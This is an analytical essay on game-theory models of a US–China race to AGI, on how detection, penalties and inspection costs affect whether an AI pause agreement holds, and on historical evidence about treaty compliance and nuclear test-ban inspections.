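Several of these disputed claims are about what one government would do if it expected the other to restrain itself, cheat or refuse. Game theorists study such problems by listing each side's choices and assigning each side a number, or payoff, for every combination. Nobody has measured what a lead in AI is worth to Beijing or Washington, so the payoffs in these models are guesses. The models are still useful for working out what would have to be true for an agreement to last.

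### Two governments, two choices

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a careful pace or accelerates by spending less on safety. One of them is certain to achieve AGI. The winner receives A and the other country receives a smaller amount, B. Countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of winning, but a careful country facing an accelerating one wins only with probability x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse, war or loss of control.

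Suppose that A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10. Calling the careful pace "restrains" and the faster one "continues", the expected payoffs are these, with the American one first:

| c = 10 | China restrains | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| United States continues | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 74 by continuing and 60 by holding back. If China continues, the United States gets 50 by continuing and 26 by holding back. Continuing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both continue and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what people mean when they say that neither side can risk stopping.

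Now suppose that both governments come to fear a loss of control much more, and c rises to 40:

| c = 40 | China restrains | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| United States continues | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

A country that breaks out of mutual restraint now gets 44 instead of the 60 it would get by continuing to hold back, so neither country wants to break out. The game changes when c exceeds the expected benefit of accelerating while the other side holds back, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 24 here.

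Fear of losing control doesn't guarantee restraint, however. If China continues, the United States does better to continue too, with a payoff of 20 rather than −4. It should hold back only if it thinks the probability that China will also hold back is greater than 24/c. That threshold is 60 per cent when c is 40 and 10 per cent when c is 240. If c is below 24, the United States should continue even if it is certain that China will hold back.

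Restraint also requires both governments to fear the risk. If Washington puts c at 40 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing continues regardless of what Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, continues too. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries assess the risk identically, which is a large assumption given how differently American and Chinese officials have talked about it.

Some modellers assume that governments have narrower aims and get a bleaker result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, and competition pushes safety work down to the minimum. But the definition leaves out the danger from AI itself, so a government that cared only about security in this sense would race however great that danger was.

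If two countries face the same choice repeatedly with no known end, each can hold back for fear that the other will stop cooperating. But AGI might end the game at any moment, so Abraham and colleagues add a chance that it arrives in each round. Using the payoffs in the first table, and leaving out any profits earned along the way, a country that cheats gains 24 only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. After that both race, and each loses 10. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 42 per cent chance of arriving in the round before the rival notices. Mutual restraint can survive even in the prisoner's dilemma if each side finds out quickly what the other is doing.

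### How good detection has to be

Suppose that both governments have signed, and count the value of keeping the agreement as zero. A government that cheats without the other side noticing gains G. If the other side finds out in time, the cheat gets none of that gain and loses L, perhaps through sanctions or a renewed race. With p as the chance of timely detection, the expected return from cheating is

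(1 − p)G − pL

Keeping the deal pays when this is negative, which means when

p > G / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 30, p must exceed 10/40, or 25 per cent. Inspectors could miss nearly three violations in four and a cheat would still lose on average. If a secret lead in AI were decisive, G might be 300, and with L still at 30, p would have to exceed 300/330, or about 91 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that some of the disagreement about whether anyone can verify an AI agreement is about how much a cheat would gain, which better sensors can't settle.

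A heavier penalty also helps. With G at 300, raising L from 30 to 300 lowers the necessary chance of detection from 91 to 50 per cent. But the penalty depends on what the other government can do to the cheat and whether it dares to do it.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the threshold for p. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest government with probability f, honesty carries an expected loss of fL, and the condition becomes p > (G + fL)/(G + L). In the easier example, a 10 per cent chance of false accusation raises the threshold from 25 to 32.5 per cent. False accusations could be fairly common where permitted and forbidden research look alike.

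The size of G depends partly on the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning before the race restarts. On that measure, verification makes an agreement more stable if it stops a defector from building a large lead, even when some cheating goes undetected.

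### Why late detection is worth little

In the calculation above, timely detection removes the gain. Inspectors can no longer do that once a government has trained a forbidden model and copied it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that detection at this stage gives "information, not a warning". The government keeps the gain, G, and at worst also suffers the penalty, L. If G is 300 and L is 30, it is 270 ahead even when caught. Late detection deters only when the penalty is larger than the gain, and a government with a decisive capability may be able to resist the penalty as well.

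Late detection is a worse problem with research, because inspectors can't confiscate a training method that several hundred people have already learned. If inspectors eventually find 80 per cent of violations but find half of those too late, the detection probability in the inequality should be 40 per cent.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how the time available for a response changes during a pause. In the model, a follower is six months behind a leading country. For either side, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2, a mutual pause 2.5 and an open race 1.0. The gain from an unanswered breakout over a pause (G) is therefore 0.7, and the loss when a pause gives way to a race (L) is 1.5. To deter cheating, the chance of timely detection must be at least 32 per cent. Detection is timely if it comes before a cheating follower reaches the capability at which the leader stopped.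 A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause takes 12 months to reach that capability.

In Gan's model, countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a later breakout goes faster. A follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up with the leader, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching it in time, which costs more. After nearly 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the governments gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project have proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than either limit.

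The dates deserve little weight. Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations and took the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's own judgement. The model also counts being overtaken temporarily as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced stage first. A more durable finding is that any fixed inspection schedule becomes less adequate each year as the stock of chips grows. Negotiators could respond by limiting the growth of compute as well as its use.

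A 32 per cent chance of detection also means that 68 per cent of attempted breakouts would succeed. The arrangement works only because a government that weighs the odds decides not to try. If leaders misjudge those odds, or care more about winning than the model's payoffs imply, inspections of that quality will usually fail to stop them.

In Gan's model, a follower learns from the leader, and learns less as it catches up, so a country that stops alone can stay ahead for longer than its original lead. For a six-month lead to take 12 months to close, about four fifths of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader. Both times are inputs to the model, so the result shows what a 12-month grace period would require but is not evidence that the United States has one.

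### What inspections give away

Governments seldom accept much inspection, even though more of it should make cheating less attractive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may secretly arm and a rival wants to stop it. The rival can offer concessions in return for restraint, or turn to sanctions, an arms race or war. The state that may arm can admit inspectors, who make secret arming easier to detect but may also learn where its forces are weak, find targets for an attack or recruit people for a coup.

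Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Suppose that a government can safely allow only enough access to give inspectors a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. In the example with a threshold of 25 per cent, a deal is possible. Where the threshold is 91 per cent, no level of access satisfies both sides, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

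Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed nothing useful except whether the state was arming, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the forbidden weapon was. Perfect inspection would expose a violation as it began, and the other side could respond as well as it could have without an agreement. So a large G rules out an agreement only when thorough inspection is dangerous or impossible. Their proof assumes that enough access can make detection certain, which is reasonable for a missile factory but much more doubtful for small, hidden AI experiments.

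The theory was tested on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use them to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to check Germany. The great powers had more success in limiting large warships, which their spies could count without inspections.

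Britain was a democracy, so its example shows that fear of inspectors isn't peculiar to authoritarian governments, although Coe and Vaynman expect it to be stronger in closed states. An inspector learns relatively little that foreigners don't already know in a country where the press reports freely and private firms own the relevant sites. If the state controls the press and the army runs the sites, the same visit may reveal corruption, a weak economy or dissent among officers. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore ambiguous, because a government that planned to cheat would refuse them, and an honest one that feared spies might too.

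Daley applies the argument to AI. An inspector checking a large training run might ask which chips ran, how they were connected, how heavily they were used and what they were computing. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Engineers are working on designs that limit what inspectors learn, but Daley doubts that anyone has shown these designs would work against a hostile state.

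Daley also describes how the problem can reinforce itself. A government that fears espionage hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspection, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage. Better analysis of the data may not help, because software that finds violations can also find secrets.

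The terms of a limit affect how much inspection it needs. Coe and Vaynman observe that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a total ban than under a limit of a hundred warheads, because a few hidden warheads matter more when the other side has none. By the same reasoning, an agreement to slow AI research might need less thorough inspection than one to halt it completely. This holds only if a small breach would give only a small advantage, which people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly would dispute.

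### Telling one use from another

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 kinds of military technology by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more unrelated secrets.

| | Few other uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
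|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements work with little access for inspectors |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections and can usually tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They later put AI there, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They think a conventional treaty on AI would fail, so they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to profitable markets.

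This is a serious warning about treaties on military AI, but it applies less directly to limits on research. The cartel would separate military systems from civilian ones, whereas the people who called for pacing in 2026 were worried about all frontier research, whoever funded it. Telling capabilities research from other work on the same chips may be as hard as recognising a military model, but large clusters are easy to find. Daley places large-scale compute between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same vat might produce beer, vaccines or a weapon.

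### What rivals know about each other

The best-known model of an AI race gives a reason for caution about the earlier models' suggestion that governments should find out as much as they can about each other's compliance. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that each decide how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster becomes. The danger grows with the number of teams, their hostility to each other and, more surprisingly, how much they know about each other's progress. Teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to give up a little more safety, while a team that can't see its rivals' progress doesn't know whether doing so would put it in front.

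Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave their teams no way to agree on restraint, so their result isn't really an argument against inspection. It does suggest that inspectors should report whether a rival is keeping the agreement while disclosing as little as possible about how close it is to a breakthrough. If the agreement collapsed and the rivals knew in detail how close they were to each other, the race that followed could be more dangerous.

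Later modellers have changed some of the assumptions. By Gan's account, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) studied how uncertainty and the decisiveness of victory affect the risk when countries know different amounts about each other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race, which the 2016 model did not. They also reduce each government's choice to pausing or racing, and assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

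The outcome then depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leader is. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race that the more capable country will probably win. It compares a race between equal rivals with one in which the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries choose the same policy.

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning | Equal rivals | One clear leader |
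|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Each pauses if it expects the other to | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the second row, the leader stops and the follower does not, which is the outcome that worries American officials. The leader will probably win anyway and has little reason to gamble, while the follower can win only by racing. In this model, a large lead can therefore make mutual restraint harder when both sides are moderately afraid and easier when they are very afraid.

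It is unclear which column fits the United States and China. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found in March 2026 that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. That suggests the two countries are nearly equal, but Roussel and colleagues define a lead more broadly, to include compute and national wealth, where the American advantage is larger.

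They argue that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, so a mutual pause may be closer than people assume. Much of their evidence comes from American opinion polls, open letters by researchers and the creation of AI safety institutes in Western countries. The model requires an estimate of how harmful each government thinks a catastrophe would be, and this evidence reveals little about the views of Chinese leaders.

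### Second place and the threat to trade

In most of these models, both sides receive the same deal, but any real agreement would start with the United States ahead. Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed the trade threat in October 2026 because China would probably refuse to accept permanent second place.

Using the earlier payoffs, suppose that winning is worth 100 to China, coming second is worth 20, and the shared risk of racing subtracts 10. If China has a 30 per cent chance of overtaking the United States, racing is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 − 10, or 34. An agreement that fixes it in second place is worth 20, so China refuses. If refusing also led to trade losses of more than 14, China would do better to sign.

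By the same arithmetic, there are two ways to get China to sign without a threat. If Chinese leaders put the shared risk at 40, racing would be worth only 4 to them, and even second place would look attractive. Alternatively, the agreement could expire after some years, which would preserve China's 30 per cent chance of finishing first and make the agreement worth 44, more than racing. Much of the difficulty comes from asking China to accept second place permanently.

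Goldstein and Salib had earlier favoured inducements. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If it worked, neither country would be second, though each would have to share its most valuable research with the other.

A trade threat could also help enforce an agreement after China had signed. In the harder detection example, G was 300 and L was 30. If a breach also led to 70 in lost trade, L would rise to 100 and the necessary chance of detection would fall from 91 to 75 per cent. However, the threat would have to remain painful for as long as the agreement lasted, and the threatened government would have good reason to find other customers.

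According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets, which gives it a threat of its own. A country whose threat fails has to carry it out and suffer harm itself. If Beijing could impose losses on the United States comparable to those Washington threatens, Washington might hesitate to carry out its threat, and Beijing would know this.

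Washington's reputation matters here too. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes American technology policy as "erratic" and "deal-driven", with the administration selling access to the highest bidder. Chinese officials who believed this might expect to buy their way out of the penalty. They might also doubt that signing would bring lasting relief, and a threat works only if the target expects to be better off complying.

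Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants AI safety talks kept entirely separate from the economic contest. She reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that the talks could become another attempt at containment. Coe and Vaynman's model strengthens this objection. Inspectors look more like spies when their country is threatening one's economy, so an economic threat that gets China to negotiate could also reduce how much inspection it will accept. Such a threat seems more promising as a penalty for breaking a balanced agreement than as a way of imposing an unequal one.

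### What the models leave out

Nearly all these models treat a state as one person with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that policy comes from many people pursuing their own aims, such as an American party that wants to win the next presidential election. A president might sign an agreement that a successor would abandon. In China, a laboratory director or a general might gain from a secret project while the country as a whole suffered the penalty. The leadership might not know about the project. Deterring the state then does little good unless the state can control its own organisations.

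Most of the models also involve two countries. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests. Abraham and colleagues mention that restraint could be easier if a laggard can cheaply copy the leader's work, because coming second may then be nearly as good as coming first, or better.

The payoff tables omit regime type, although the argument in Dodge and Hochberg's essay (National Institute for Public Policy, July 2026) depends on it. In the detection inequality, a free press, independent courts and protected whistleblowers raise the probability that someone exposes a violation, regardless of what foreign inspectors do.

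The same inspections could then deter one country but not the other. Suppose that inspectors have a 15 per cent chance of catching a violation in either country, and that a violation has a 50 per cent chance of coming out by other means in the United States but only a 10 per cent chance in China. If these chances are independent, the total chance of detection is 57.5 per cent in the United States and 23.5 per cent in China. With a threshold of 25 per cent, the agreement would deter Washington and just fail to deter Beijing, even though both governments had the same aims and willingness to cheat. Raising the inspectors' chance from 15 to 17 per cent would deter both.

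## Do authoritarian states break more agreements? Statistical studies

In the last example, Beijing and Washington were equally willing to cheat and differed only in how likely they were to get caught. Dodge and Hochberg, in their case against an AI agreement, assume that authoritarian governments are also more willing to cheat. Political scientists have tested that assumption on several large collections of treaties. Much of this work concerns military alliances, because it is easy to see whether a state fought beside its ally.

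### Alliances in wartime

The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found some support for the assumption that authoritarian states break more agreements in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003). Leeds studied wars between 1816 and 1944 in which a treaty required an ally to act, and compared what each ally did with the treaty's terms. Allies kept about 75 per cent of their commitments. Non-democracies were more likely than democracies to break theirs, which Leeds attributed to the greater political damage that elected leaders suffer when they go back on a promise. But major powers were also more likely to break commitments than smaller states, and so were states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed. The United States and China are both major powers, and the balance of power between them would probably change greatly during an AI agreement that lasted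 for years.

*Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2004) found instead that democracies joined their allies' wars less often than other states did. Democracies' alliances last longer, but a state can belong to an alliance for decades without ever having to fight for it. Gartzke and Gleditsch argue that elections bring in new leaders and coalitions, who may not want to fight to keep a predecessor's promise. An American president who inherited an AI agreement might likewise not want to keep it.

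The overall record also looks worse when it includes more recent wars. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that states had kept 50 per cent of their commitments, with a lower rate after 1945 than before. States kept 41 per cent of their defence pact commitments. By the paper's coding, the United States honoured none of its alliance commitments after 1945.

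A score of zero is strange for a country whose alliances have mostly survived. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, attributes it to the method. The data include only alliances that faced a war, so a pact that deters an attack never appears. An ally must also join the fighting to count as reliable. American forces took military measures to support Taiwan during the Strait crisis of 1958 but did not enter a war, so the case looks like a broken promise. The zero score for the most powerful democracy is a problem for anyone who uses these figures to argue that democracies keep their word.

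Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, suggest that democracies might look more reliable than they are because they tend to cluster in peaceful regions, where allies seldom call on one another and so have few chances to renege. Nieman and Gibler modelled regime type and surrounding threats together, using data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001. After accounting for the threats, they found that democracies were about as reliable as other states. In a later article for a general audience, they give the example of France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 although both were democracies.

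If these findings are right, the rivalry between the United States and China is a bigger warning sign than China's form of government, and it applies to both countries. However, states usually have to honor an alliance only in a rare emergency, and doing so means risking their soldiers. A limit on AI research would require a state to hold back every day, and a state that broke it might face no consequences unless somebody noticed.

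### Courts matter more than elections

Monetary law is a closer parallel, because it requires governments to refrain from something. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may choose to accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which forbids them to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. Acceptance is permanent. A government that later runs short of foreign currency is strongly tempted to break the rule, and the IMF publishes data showing whether it has.

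Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. To find out who broke the rule, Simmons used 691 yearly observations of committed states from 1982 to 1995, and measured democracy and the rule of law separately. Simmons scored the rule of law on a six-point scale from a firm that advises investors on political risk. Higher scores go to countries with strong courts, sound political institutions and orderly succession.

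Democracy made practically no difference, but the rule of law made a large one. Moving from 2.3 to 5.7 on the rule-of-law scale lowered the probability of a violation by 0.45, with economic conditions and the behaviour of neighbouring countries held constant. Simmons argues that governments known for respecting property and contracts have more to lose by breaking the rule, because investors notice and take their business elsewhere, whereas a violation by an already erratic government doesn't surprise them.

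This is the best statistical support for Dodge and Hochberg's argument, which depends more on American courts and laws than on American elections. It suggests some caution about China and Russia, whose courts do not constrain their rulers. But the mechanism may not carry over to AI. Importers and lenders suffer directly when a government stops them from getting dollars, but a secret research project would not hurt them in the same way, and some might profit from it.

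States with more competent bureaucracies were also more likely to break Article VIII. Moving from a low to a high score for bureaucratic quality raised the probability of a violation by 0.38, perhaps because a government needs capable officials to run currency controls. A covert AI project would also need capable officials, and China has many.

A country's record in these data is almost no guide to its trustworthiness. Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States are among the 38 members with perfect records, while China is among the violators. But China had been committed for at most three years, and Simmons warns that several of the perfect records also cover very few years. Britain broke the rule in 16 per cent of its years of commitment and Iceland in 64 per cent.

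### States sign what they already meant to do

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996 that a high rate of compliance may show only that governments choose undemanding treaties. States decide whether to sign partly based on whether they expect to want to comply, so those that sign differ from those that do not even before the treaty has any effect.

Suppose that 100 states consider a treaty banning a weapon. Eighty of them have no use for it and will never build it. The other 20 want it, and half of those will succeed in building it whether they sign or not. The treaty changes nobody's behaviour. If most of the uninterested states sign and most of the interested ones stay out, the record might look like this:

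| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| States with no use for the weapon | 76 | 4 |
| States that want it | 4 | 16 |
| States that build it | 2 | 8 |
| Share without the weapon | 97.5% | 60% |

An observer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the treaty works very well.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, showed how much this matters by reanalysing Simmons's own data. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, and countries that had not did so in 76 per cent. But much of the change came before they signed. Among countries that eventually accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before acceptance. In those years, once von Stein allowed for economic conditions, they already behaved much like members that had signed. The IMF encouraged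 this by generally urging countries to accept the article only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

Some of a government's reasons for signing, such as its real commitment to open markets, cannot be measured directly. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a state signs, one for whether a signatory restricts payments, and one for whether a non-signatory does. If states that are more likely to sign than the measured factors predict also restrict payments less than predicted, the model attributes that difference to selection rather than to the treaty. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect of Article VIII estimated by the standard method. After this correction, signing made a country 13 per cent less likely to reimpose restrictions in the first year after lifting them. By the second year the effect was almost zero, compared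 with 23 per cent under the standard method.

Von Stein concludes that Article VIII worked mainly as a screen, since the effort needed to qualify kept out governments that did not intend to comply. Negotiators could use the same idea for AI by requiring each side to open its data centres and account for its chips before any limit took effect. A government that planned to cheat would find this difficult. But a screen only tests a government's intentions when it signs. If its circumstances change, as they might after an unexpected breakthrough, von Stein's results suggest that having signed will do little to restrain it.

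The Non-Proliferation Treaty does better in this kind of analysis. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that its members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that states keen on treaties of all kinds were more likely to join. Part of the difference may be that the treaty comes with inspections, while Article VIII relied largely on investors. The result is encouraging for an inspected AI agreement, but it is an average over many states, most of which had no serious weapons programme to give up.

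Selection can also create a false difference in compliance between democracies and autocracies. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds analysed the design of alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003. They argue that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking a promise and therefore prefer limited or flexible promises that they can probably keep.

Autocracies could look far less honest than democracies just because more of their promises are hard to keep. Suppose every government breaks 5 per cent of its easy promises and 40 per cent of its hard ones. If 90 per cent of democracies' promises are easy, they will break 8.5 per cent overall. If only half of autocracies' promises are easy, they will break 22.5 per cent, even though any two governments would behave alike when facing the same promise. A serious limit on AI research would be a hard promise for every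 government, so a democracy's good record on easier promises would be a poor guide to whether it would keep this one.

### Not all autocracies are alike

A single democracy score groups autocracies in which a party committee can remove the leader with those in which nobody dares to contradict the ruler. Jessica Weeks separated them in a 2008 study of militarised disputes, which measured how often the targets of threats resisted. Her theory was that targets take a threat more seriously when the leader making it would suffer at home for backing down. Threats from most kinds of autocracy, including single-party states, were about as credible as those from democracies, because party elites could punish a leader who embarrassed the country. The main exceptions were some monarchies and the personalist regimes, in which one ruler controls the army, the party and appointments.

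In 2014 Christopher Way and Weeks applied the distinction to nuclear weapons. Earlier statistical work had mostly found no clear link between democracy and attempts to build the bomb. Way and Weeks separated personalist rulers from other autocrats and found that the personalists were substantially more likely to pursue it. They argued that such rulers worry more about foreigners overthrowing them and have fewer colleagues who can stop a costly and dangerous project. Some of the pursuing states had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and others had not, so the study measures willingness to seek nuclear weapons better than it measures willingness to break agreements.

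In the same year, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez published a study of cooperation more generally, using records of events between pairs of states. They found that single-party regimes cooperated more than personalist ones. They attribute this to single-party regimes having leaders who answer to others, policies that are harder to reverse and decisions that outsiders can follow more easily. But most events in such data are small, such as visits, aid and statements of support, and a government can cooperate extensively in these ways while hiding a weapons programme.

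The studies largely agree that personalist rulers are the riskier partners. It is less clear that party elites would make a leader keep an AI agreement. In Weeks's theory, these elites punish a leader for a public failure, but if a secret breach gave the country a decisive lead, most senior party figures would probably be pleased. They would have reason to object mainly if they thought exposure was likely and would deprive them of something they valued, such as export markets. So even in a party-led state, the domestic check on cheating depends on outsiders having a good chance of detecting it.

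### Cheating that nobody recorded

Every dataset of violations contains only the violations that somebody discovered. This matters little for broken alliances or currency controls, which are hard to hide, but it matters a lot for secret weapons work and would matter for AI research.

The previous section supposed a 57.5 per cent chance that somebody would expose an American violation and a 23.5 per cent chance for a Chinese one. If each country secretly broke 20 per cent of its agreements, historians would record a rate of 11.5 per cent for the United States and 4.7 per cent for China, so the United States would appear to break agreements more than twice as often. If both had a recorded rate of 5 per cent, the true rates would be about 9 per cent for the United States and 21 per cent for China.

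The bias can also work against closed states. Western intelligence services watch their adversaries more closely than their friends, and researchers may be quicker to treat an ambiguous incident as cheating when a dictatorship is responsible. For some agreements, that extra attention could outweigh the secrecy. But a finding that autocracies and democracies cheat equally often should carry less weight where cheating is easy to hide, because the two may differ in how much of their cheating goes undetected.

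None of the datasets was built around the kind of agreement that AI would require, in which great powers accept limits on their own research. Alliance treaties oblige states to help each other, and Article VIII governs payments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does forbid a technology, but it allows the United States, Russia and China to keep their nuclear weapons, so the evidence comes from weaker states under pressure from stronger ones. There have been too few agreements in which great powers limited their own research for a statistical model to separate the effect of regime type from other differences between the parties.

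### China and Russia

Scholars usually classify China as a party-led state and Russia under Vladimir Putin as a personalist one. The findings of Weeks and of Mattes and Rodríguez suggest that, judged by regime type alone, China should be a somewhat better partner than Russia. Simmons's results count against both, because neither has independent courts. The alliance studies give no firm reason to think either is much less reliable than a democracy facing a similar threat.

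China's classification as a party-led state is less certain than it used to be. Most of these datasets end before Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. Xi has since abolished the limit on presidential terms and removed many potential rivals. If senior officials can no longer restrain or replace him, the favourable findings about party-led states may fit China today less well than they fit China in the 1990s.

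Regime type mainly affects the penalty for getting caught. In the easier of the earlier illustrative examples, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, inspectors needed a 25 per cent chance of catching a breach in time. A party leader might expect a penalty of that size, because colleagues as well as foreign governments would react. If a personalist ruler expected to lose only 10, inspectors would need a 50 per cent chance. A negotiator who is unsure what kind of ruler Xi has become should ask for inspections that meet the higher figure.

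## How arms-control treaties dealt with research

Great powers have rarely limited their own research, and the texts and negotiating records of arms-control treaties help to explain why. Drafters usually left laboratory work unrestricted and limited the first step that another country could observe, such as an explosion, a field test or a stockpile. The main exceptions are limits on countries that had lost a war or were under heavy sanctions, and a 1946 American plan that never took effect.

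### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests and began negotiating a permanent ban. The talks covered explosions but not weapon design. Other countries can detect an explosion in the air, underwater or in space from a distance. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists could not always tell the two apart. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that the US government believed a country could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons. A government could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley notes that this technique was real, but that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and that opponents of a ban could pick the most alarming ones.

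The Americans therefore wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to a chronology in Time, they suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. Moscow withdrew that offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Nikita Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, but would accept only two or three. By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their request to seven.

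A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, spoke informally twice with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently came away thinking Dean had offered two to four inspections a year. Dean insisted the figure was eight to ten, and an aide who had been at the meetings agreed. Khrushchev then wrote to accept the supposed offer, but Kennedy said Dean had never made it.

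Daley calls both numbers, three inspections and seven, political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. No seismologist had calculated that either was enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 tremors a year look suspicious and that inspectors choose among them at random. If one is a secret test, three inspections have a 3 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 7 per cent chance. If a cheat needs ten tests to develop a weapon, the chance of catching at least one rises to 27 per cent with three inspections and 53 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would do better, because they would visit the most suspicious sites first. But whether either number was adequate depended on how many tests a useful weapon required, which was a question about research.

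Both sides looked for a way around the problem. Soviet and American scientists endorsed placing sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on each other's territory. Kennedy replied that his scientists wanted many more than the two or three Khrushchev had mentioned, and his science adviser thought the boxes would not replace inspections. In April 1963, according to the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the Western governments suggested a total of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

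On 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would allow no inspections. According to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*, the American envoy, Averell Harriman, reported by telegram that there was "obviously no use arguing" and that the two envoys had offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water without inspection. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev's main purpose was to isolate China, which was refusing to join. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty three weeks later.

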